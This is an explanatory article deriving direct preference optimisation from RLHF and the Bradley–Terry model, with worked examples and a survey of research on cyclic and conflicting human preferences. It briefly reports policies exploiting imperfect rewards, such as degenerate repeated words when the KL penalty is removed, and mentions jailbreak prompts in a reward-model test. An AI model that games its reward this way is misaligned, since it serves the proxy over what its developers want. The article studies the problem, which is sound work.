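# How direct preference optimisation is derived from RLHF and from cross-entropy on preferences

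## How RLHF learns from paired comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a judge has marked one response in each pair as better. It needs a single loss function, of a kind long used for yes-or-no classification. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives that loss from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and more elaborate procedure that learns from the same pairs in two stages. First, developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, to agree with the judges' choices. Then they train the language model towards responses with high scores, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, Anthropic to train Claude and Meta to train Llama 2.

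### Policies and the distance between them

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. If the first token of a two-token response has probability 0.5, and the second has probability 0.4 given the first, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. RLHF usually treats the entire response as one action. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the prompts come from a dataset, a response does not determine the next prompt, and the reward applies to the complete text.

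Training starts from a model that can already answer questions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. The usual measure of how far the trained policy has moved from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The logarithm is the natural one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, each with probability 0.5 under the reference policy. A policy that gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2 then has a divergence of 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it reaches log 2, about 0.69, for a policy that always answers A. Swapping the two policies changes 0.19 to 0.22, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the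 original order, the average is over responses that the trained policy produces, so a response that is very rare under the reference policy adds a lot to the divergence if the trained policy produces it often.

### Fitting a reward to pairs

People are poor at scoring the quality of a text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, at first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and ratings drifted during training as labellers got used to the model's new output. Paired comparisons avoid much of this trouble, and statisticians already had a model for them.

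Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published that model in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traces his interest to taste tests, which have no natural unit of measurement and tire the judge's senses when there are many samples at once. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. In the pooled data the diets look nearly equal, with 8, 12 and 10 choices, and Bradley attributes the large overall effect to disagreement between the judges. One set of scores for both judges describes neither of them well, and a single reward model fitted to the choices of many labellers can have the same problem.

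In the Bradley–Terry model every response y has a score r(y), and the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.73 at z = 1 and about 0.27 at z = −1. Its inverse is the log-odds, or logit, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.73 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, whose logarithm is about 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) also writes the logit of a preference as a difference of strengths, and credits the original model to Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out for chess in the 1920s.

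The model predicts the probability that a judge will prefer one text to another, because judges disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, two of the authors made the same pick about 60% of the time. Two hired labellers agreed 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to modern reinforcement learning, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, taking three to five seconds on average. One network learned a reward from these answers while another learned to maximise that reward. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the learning program's interactions with its environment, and five hours of their time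 or less was enough for most tasks. The paper compares the learned reward to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

To fit a reward model to language data, developers minimise the following quantity, averaged over the recorded pairs:

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

The symbol y_w stands for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. This is ordinary binary cross-entropy, although it appears to lack a term. Binary cross-entropy scores a predicted probability q against an outcome t, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

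−[ t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q) ]

Let the event be "the labeller prefers A to B", and let the current scores be r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0, so that q = σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the labeller chose A, then t = 1, the second term vanishes, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the labeller chose B, then t = 0, the first term vanishes, and the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. Since 0.27 ≈ σ(−1), and −1 is r(y_w) − r(y_l) when B is the preferred response, the loss in both cases is −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). This expression has only one term because the preferred response is always written first.

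Christiano and colleagues kept both terms because their labellers could also declare a tie. A clear choice put weight 1 on one term and 0 on the other, while a tie put one half on each. With the scores above, the loss for a tie is about 0.81, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the two scores are equal. They also assumed a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice. The usual loss for language models leaves out both ties and random answers, and treats each recorded choice as certain.

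The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response. Lambert notes that developers usually train it for a single pass over the data because it overfits easily.

### Optimising against the reward

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The average E is over prompts from a dataset and responses that the policy π generates. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy.

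The two-response prompt shows the trade-off. Let the rewards be 1 for A and 0 for B, and let β be 0.5. The reference policy splits its probability evenly and scores 0.5 on this objective. A policy that always answers A scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.65. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.8 scores about 0.70, and the maximum score, about 0.72, is reached at a probability of 0.88. Raising β to 2 lowers the best probability for A to 0.62.

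Real prompts have far too many possible responses for such sums. Developers also cannot differentiate the objective directly, as they would an ordinary loss, because the policy generates text by sampling discrete tokens. They therefore use reinforcement learning, and the standard algorithm in early RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The training program samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts each score by subtracting β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The average of this subtracted term is the KL penalty. The program then updates the policy to make responses with high adjusted scores more likely, and limits the size of each update. PPO also needs a value function, another network that estimates the expected reward. Lambert counts four models in all, though some later algorithms omit the value function.

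The loop takes a lot of computation and may not reach the maximum. Ziegler and colleagues, who used a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 for their main experiments, sampled two million responses per training run. In one test with a smaller model, they knew the reward function exactly and could estimate the best possible policy's reward. After two million samples, PPO was still well short of that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. They based the estimate on a formula for the optimal policy, which is also the starting point for deriving DPO.

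One reason for the penalty is that the reward model was trained on responses like the starting model's, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. During training, the policy will find text that scores higher than it deserves. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. When they left out the KL term, the continuations degenerated into strings such as "easily easily easily". An entropy bonus, which rewards variety without reference to the starting model, produced similar nonsense.

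The penalty also keeps responses varied, because without it the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In the style experiments, it helped define the task: labellers judged only tone or vividness, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. A bug that reversed the sign of the reward demonstrated this effect by accident. Reversing the reward would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model still produced natural language, though of the kind labellers were instructed to rate lowest.

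How far β lets the policy move from the reference policy varies a good deal. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. For positive continuations, they adjusted it during training to hold the divergence at 10. At that divergence, the policy's responses are, in geometric average, about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy.

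Changing β cannot fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. In the summarisation experiments, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time, even though 98% of the model's sentences were copied whole from the article. The researchers suspect that labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

### One loss in place of two stages

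Rafailov and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, released DPO in May 2023. It removes the separate reward model, and it removes the sampling of responses during training; developers train the policy directly on the recorded pairs, with the frozen reference policy as the only other network. For each pair the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of r. The log-ratio gap h is log(π/π_ref) for the preferred response minus the same quantity for the rejected one, and the margin m = βh is the input to the sigmoid. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so h is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If a labeller has preferred A to B in the two-response example and the policy has moved to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, then h is log 1.6 − log 0.4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.5, the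 margin is about 0.69 and the loss has fallen to about 0.41.

DPO took some months to catch on. According to Lambert, who worked on several of the models concerned, no clearly influential model used it until the autumn of 2023, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 succeeded with a lower learning rate than people had been trying. Variants multiplied through 2024. Lambert judged in late 2026 that reinforcement learning still continues "to win out" over simpler methods, despite requiring much more investment in infrastructure, for reasons he finds hard to quantify.

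In the example, the policy that maximised the RLHF objective with β at 0.5 gave A a probability of 0.88 and B 0.12. For that policy h is 2 and the margin m is 1, which equals the difference between the two rewards. This match suggests why a single loss might replace the two stages. But the example is simple, with two responses, known rewards and a policy that can take any value. Real training data consist mostly of single choices by people whose preferences may not follow any score, and the policy is a network that cannot represent every distribution. Under which assumptions does minimising the single loss yield the policy that the two stages would have produced?

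## When a preference can be written as a difference of two values

DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry model as reward modelling. The model assumes that a preference depends only on the difference between two scores. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because the preferences for a few pairs then determine the preferences for pairs that nobody has compared.

### Log-odds add along a chain

Suppose judges prefer response a to response b with probability 0.8, and b to c with probability 0.7. The odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. In the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of a preference equal a difference of scores, and r(b) cancels when the two differences meet:

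logit p(a ≻ b) + logit p(b ≻ c) = [r(a) − r(b)] + [r(b) − r(c)] = r(a) − r(c) = logit p(a ≻ c)

Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so the odds that judges prefer a to c must be 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, which is a probability of 9.33/10.33, or 0.903. If the true probability is 0.75, the odds are only 3 and no reward fits all three pairs. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures such a departure as the true log-odds minus the log-odds the model implies, about −1.1 here.

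Replacing the sigmoid with another rising curve would not help. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition that every such model satisfies. If a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c with at least the larger of those two probabilities, which here is 0.8. A probability of 0.85 would satisfy this condition but still violate Bradley–Terry.

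Conversely, if log-odds add along every chain, a reward exists and can be calculated from the preference probabilities. One response gets a score of 0, and each other response gets its log-odds against that one. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so judges could in principle have 45 unrelated preference probabilities, but the model has only nine free numbers to describe them.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions sufficient for annotators' choices to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Every response has a true score that is the same for everybody. Each annotator perceives that score plus a personal error, and picks the response with the higher perceived score. If the difference between two errors has a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the formula holds exactly.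 Under these conditions, annotators can disagree about a pair only because of their errors, and the typical size of those errors must be the same for every pair.

Preferences can also fit the model because of how developers collect the data, whatever the judges are like. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) considers datasets in which the preferred and rejected responses come from two separate sources, drawn independently for each prompt. Suppose a good generator writes response a with probability 0.5 and response b with probability 0.3, while a bad generator writes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. The pair appears with a preferred with probability 0.5 × 0.3 and with b preferred with probability 0.3 × 0.1, so the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of a. Each response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability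 under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. This gives log 5 for a and 0 for b, and the difference between them is the log odds. Datasets built from a strong and a weak model come close to this arrangement, but pairs that people judge after the fact may not.

### What unlimited data recover

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 100 to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged. The same is true of adding any function f(x) of the prompt, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) predict the same preferences. A score of 5 for an answer about cooking and 2 for an answer about tax law therefore do not show that the cooking answer is better for its purpose. This ambiguity is harmless in the second stage of RLHF, because f(x) changes the expected reward of every policy by the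 same amount and so does not change which policy is best.

The data determine the spacing of the scores. Doubling every score would turn a difference of 1 into a difference of 2, which would raise the predicted preference from 0.73 to 0.88.

To get the spacing right, the training loss has to reward accurate probabilities, and cross-entropy does. Suppose judges prefer a to b with probability p and the model predicts q. The average loss over many judgements is

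−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The derivative of the average cross-entropy with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the loss is lowest. With p = 0.7, the average loss is 0.611 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Absolute error is improper. Its average for the same p is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a model trained on it would predict a probability of 0 or 1 wherever there was a majority.

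Pukdee and colleagues extend this to a whole dataset. They prove that the population loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between true and predicted preferences, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears. If Bradley–Terry holds and the model can express the right scores, minimising the loss recovers the true probability for every pair that the data cover. The difference in reward is then simply the log-odds of that probability. (When judges are unanimous the log-odds are infinite, a case with troubles of its own.)

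In practice, a typical preference dataset compares each response only once, so developers can't estimate each response's score separately, and the reward model has to infer it from features the response shares with others. Sun and colleagues show that the fitted reward differences can still converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the network reads a fixed numerical summary of each text and the true reward varies smoothly enough. Convergence is poor where preferences are lopsided, because misjudging a preference of 0.98 as 0.99 shifts the reward difference by 0.70, while misjudging 0.50 as 0.51 shifts it by only 0.04.

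### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.7, and the three pairs appear equally often. Matching each probability requires a score difference of 0.85, but the three differences around the loop always sum to zero.

The loss is lowest when its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which happens when the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually has. Each response here wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other. Equal scores predict 50% against both, which gives the same total, and because the loss is convex, no other fit does better. The fitted model's average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for the true probabilities, and more data will not close that gap. Since every response gets the same reward, the best policy for this reward is the reference policy.

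The scores are tied only because each pair is compared equally often. If the data contain twice as many comparisons of a with b as of either other pair, the best fit puts a above c by 0.16 and c above b by 0.16. Judges prefer c to a and b to c, so the scores for two of the three pairs are in the wrong order.

Preferences across a group can form a cycle of this kind even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the classic example, named after the Marquis de Condorcet. One third of a population ranks the responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the last third c, a, b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. The paper requires only that a reward be higher for whichever response in a pair the majority prefers, which is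 a much weaker condition than Bradley–Terry. Barring exact ties, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost inevitable as the number of responses grows, under a standard random model of how people form rankings. With three responses, only about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. The result is a less serious problem for RLHF than it sounds, because the theorem assumes that no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest. This is false of most prompts, where some answers are nonsense. A single cycle anywhere among the responses also counts as a failure, however small the majorities.

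### A population that wants different things

Disagreement among judges can distort the scores even when their pooled preferences contain no cycle. Suppose half the judges value a over b by 3, the other half value b over a by 1, and each half follows its own Bradley–Terry model. The first half choose a with probability σ(3) = 0.95 and the second with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. The pooled probability of choosing a is 0.61, which gives a score difference of 0.45 in log-odds, although the mean difference in value is 1.

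The sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends, so a choice between two responses carries little information about how much the chooser cares. If the first group's difference rises from 3 to 30, the mean difference rises to 14.5, but the pooled preference only rises from 0.61 to 0.63, because those judges were already choosing a almost every time. If the first group's difference stays at 3 but the group shrinks to 30% of the population, the fitted difference is negative, at −0.10, even though the mean difference is still positive, at 0.2.

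The misfit appears only when there is a third response, because some score difference fits the probability for any single pair perfectly. In the table, both groups agree that a is better than c by 2, but they disagree about where b belongs.

| Pair | Group 1 difference | Group 2 difference | Mean difference | Pooled preference | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
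| b over c | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| a over c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.00 |

The log-odds in the first two rows sum to 0.90, well below the 2.00 in the third. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting single set of scores separates a from b by 0.74 and a from c by 1.48. The fitted difference between a and b therefore rises from 0.45, when they are the only pair, to 0.74 once the data include c, although nobody's opinion of a or b has changed. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models.

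*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with more at stake. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but may deprive a poorer student of the chance to go to college.

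### What the fitted score measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when the data sample all pairs uniformly, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random judge prefers it to a random alternative. As in the circular example, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins at the best fit. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the response that wins more often overall has the higher score. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), also ranks responses by Borda count when there is enough data and the policy can take any form.

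A Borda count depends on which alternatives a response meets. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally common types of user and three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean value | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest mean. If response 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives in the data and the other two split the rest equally, DPO ranks response 2 above response 1. At 4%, it ranks response 1 above response 2. Even unlimited data would not remove this dependence, because the share changes what DPO estimates. The same paper describes a tendency to promote mediocrity. For example, one third of users love long summaries, one third love short ones and one third mildly prefer medium length. The medium summary ranks first because two of the three groups prefer it to a long summary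 and two prefer it to a short one, although no group strongly favours it.

Borda counts also invite strategic voting. An annotator who misreports some preferences can sometimes pull the learned reward closer to their own.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the mean value in general, even with unlimited comparisons, if the data do not record who made them, because two populations with different mean values can produce identical choices. They also find that the fitted scores rank responses by mean value if individual deviations from the mean are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for each. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition, since opinions vary far more about the grant than about most other content.

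Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person whom the fitted reward describes a "mythical" user, and bound how much average value real users can lose when a policy is trained for that user. Suppose people's values lie between 0 and 1, and let s measure how sharply their choices respond to differences in value. The loss is measured by the ratio of the best achievable average value to the trained policy's average value, in the worst case over all populations. For large s, this ratio is at least about s for both RLHF and DPO, even when the policy doesn't have to stay near the reference policy. When it does, the ratio can grow exponentially with s. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win pairwise comparisons against other policies without using scores, keeps the ratio to about s/2 in both settings. These are worst cases, and a typical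 population may lose far less.

An experiment with a real dataset shows a milder version of the problem. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, annotators compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so the purpose of the comparison plays the role of the hidden group. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on all the data judged helpfulness correctly 68% of the time, but scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. The researchers then trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of the range. This reduced the 25% to 13%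 and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports a similar bias in DPO itself. Two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, favoured the majority's preferences and did poorly on the minority's after DPO training on conflicting opinions.

### How far real judgements depart from the model

People often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators for each pair. Leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or a slight difference, annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Length was the most common cause, and others included formatting and prompts with more than one sensible reading. Plain errors by the chatbot contributed to 14% of the disagreements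 in one dataset and 24% in the other.

Such disagreement is consistent with Bradley–Terry, in which a 60–40 split corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. However, the trained reward models failed to reproduce the splits. They scored the two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. This is partly because developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-one vote gets the same label as a unanimous one. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, a reward model trained on majority choices gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.66 of being preferred. Training on every individual label reduced this to 0.58.

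The largest direct test of additivity comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million of its votes. For pairs of models that had met head to head, it compared the log-odds from their direct contests with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. Additivity held almost exactly for unrelated models, whose direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each unit of implied log-odds. It failed for related models. The log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicts, and those between different sizes of one generation were 1.26 times the prediction. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive contests, where other results implied 60.3%. A likely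 explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so less noise enters the comparison.

Each model's score is an average over many prompts, which could hide worse departures on individual prompts. Still, the finding may matter for DPO, whose training pairs often consist of two samples from one model. In human judgements of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that such pairs were 1.17 times as decisive as the model predicts. The effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone, and they leave the question open.

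Language models now supply many of the labels, and their judgements have been easier to test for cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of comparisons between long answers, reports cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are weak evidence on their own, since choosing at random on each of three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) allowed for chance by testing whether noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies in language models' own preferences, and rejected that explanation for every combination of model and dataset. The equivalent test on people would need many judgements of all three pairs among the same three responses. Ordinary preference data compares each response only once, so it cannot reveal cycles even if they are common.

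### The case for using it anyway

One argument for the Bradley–Terry model is that it uses nine numbers in place of 45, so every comparison helps to estimate the others. A reward network can also score a response that no judge has seen. Fang and colleagues add that, among all sets of preference probabilities with the same average win rates, Bradley–Terry has the greatest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond those averages. They compare its role to that of the normal distribution. Richer models exist, including mixtures with several sets of scores, but statisticians find them notoriously hard to analyse.

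The errors also tend to be small where they are easiest to measure. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for family resemblance, no model moved more than three places on the leaderboard.

Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model doesn't need to get the probabilities right. To pick the best of several sampled responses, it only has to rank them correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that. They therefore train ordinary classifiers as reward models, without the Bradley–Terry structure.

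Their argument is sound for picking the best of a sample, but it does not carry over to RLHF with a KL penalty, where the size of a reward difference determines how far the policy moves. In the earlier example with two responses, where the reward difference was 1 and β was 0.5, the best policy gave A a probability of 0.88. Doubling the difference leaves the ranking unchanged but raises that probability to 0.98. The mixed population above had a mean difference of 1 and a fitted difference of 0.45. With the same β, the policy trained on the fitted reward would give A a probability of 0.71, whereas one trained on the mean difference would give it 0.88.

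## From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

RLHF learns a reward from preferences, then uses that reward to train a policy. An exact formula gives the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective for a given reward. DPO rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitutes this expression into the cross-entropy loss for reward models, so that training on preference pairs adjusts the policy directly.

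### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Its answers to one prompt then place no limit on its answers to another, so the best policy is simply the best distribution for each prompt. For a single prompt x, the score of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Both sums are averages over the responses that π produces. Combining them and taking out a factor of −β gives

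J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the bracket is a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

This has almost the form of a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the numbers π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) do not sum to 1, so they are not probabilities. Their sum is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

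Dividing each number by Z(x) produces a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The denominator inside the logarithm is therefore Z(x) π*(y|x), and the logarithm splits into log(π/π*) − log Z(x). Because the probabilities in π sum to 1, averaging the constant log Z(x) leaves it unchanged. The score becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the KL divergence depends on π, so the best policy minimises it. A KL divergence is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t. With t = π*/π, this gives −KL(π‖π*) = Σ_y π log(π*/π) ≤ Σ_y (π* − π) ≤ 0. Equality requires t = 1 everywhere, so π = π*. The highest possible score is therefore β log Z(x), and only π* achieves it. Rafailov and colleagues give this proof in an appendix. The formula for π* is older, and the earliest source they cite for it is a 2007 paper on robot control.

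In the following example a prompt has three possible responses and β is 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability π_ref | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| π_ref × exp(r) | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 | Z = 2.793 |
| Optimal probability π* | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1 |
| log(π*/π_ref) | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 | |

The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a KL divergence of 0.323 from the reference policy, so it scores 1.027, which is log 2.793. The reference policy scores 0.700. A policy that always gives response 3 gets the full reward of 2, but its penalty is log 5, or 1.609, so it scores 0.391.

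π* is hard to use even though its formula is known, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives log π* = log π_ref + r/β − log Z. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

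The term β log(π*/π_ref) is the implicit reward of the policy π*. In the example, the implicit rewards are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Adding log Z = 1.027 to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

Z(x) is still there, and it is still too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other removes β log Z(x):

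r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π*(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) )

For responses 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.973 − (−1.027) = 2, which is the difference between their rewards. The optimal and reference policies are therefore enough to calculate the Bradley–Terry preference probability. Judges prefer response 3 to response 1 with probability σ(2), or 0.881.

The last step replaces the unknown π* with a policy π that a developer can train, and scores its predictions against the recorded choices with cross-entropy. For a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

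−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is the DPO loss. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models.

In the example, training should stop when the margin m equals the true reward difference, where the average loss is lowest. If 88.1% of a large group of judges choose response 3 over response 1, that difference is 2. The loss starts at 0.693 when m is 0, falls to 0.365 when m is 2, and would rise to 0.406 if m reached 3.

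The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Each pick has a probability proportional to exp(r). In the example, the probability of the ranking 3, 2, 1 is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Replacing r with the implicit reward divides every exp(r) by the same factor, so no probability changes. Rafailov and colleagues use this to derive a version of the loss for rankings.

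### The soft value of a prompt

The term that cancels, β log Z(x), is the best score any policy can achieve on the prompt. In reinforcement learning this is called a soft value. It is a value because it measures how good a situation is under the best policy, and it is soft because the penalty keeps that policy from always choosing the response with the highest reward. With β at 0.1, the soft value in the example is 1.84, close to the highest reward of 2. With β at 10, it is 0.73, close to the reference policy's average reward of 0.7.

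A response is more likely under π* than under the reference policy only if its reward exceeds the soft value, which is 1.027 here. Response 2 has a reward of 1, so its probability drops from 0.300 to 0.292, although judges prefer it to response 1 in 73% of comparisons. The optimal policy makes both responses less likely, yet the margin between them is exactly right.

Preferred responses often become less likely during DPO training. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) gives a general reason. Averaged over responses from the reference policy, the implicit reward equals −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. In the example, the average is −0.327. Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses. If that model has learned their distribution exactly, the average log-probability of those responses must fall as the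 policy moves away from the reference.

Subtracting the soft value, β log Z(x), from the reward does not change the best policy, but Rafailov and colleagues note that PPO's training updates can be very noisy without this subtraction. DPO does not need an estimate of the soft value, but PPO can train a value network to approximate it, which is difficult in itself. Some earlier projects instead used the reward of a single human-written answer.

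The cancellation fails when two responses answer different prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same reference probabilities but rewards of 3, 4 and 5. Its optimal policy and implicit rewards are the same as before, but its soft value is higher, at 4.027. The worst response to the second prompt has a reward of 3, and the best response to the first has a reward of 2. If judges could compare rewards across prompts, they would prefer the response with the reward of 3 with probability σ(1), or 0.73. The implicit rewards of these two responses are −1.027 and 0.973, which would give a probability of σ(−2), or 0.12. The DPO loss is therefore valid only for pairs that share a prompt.

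### The same loss, token by token

The derivation above treats a whole response as one action, which is called a bandit problem. But a language model chooses one token at a time, and PPO estimates values for partial responses. *From r to Q* therefore derives the DPO loss treating each token as an action.

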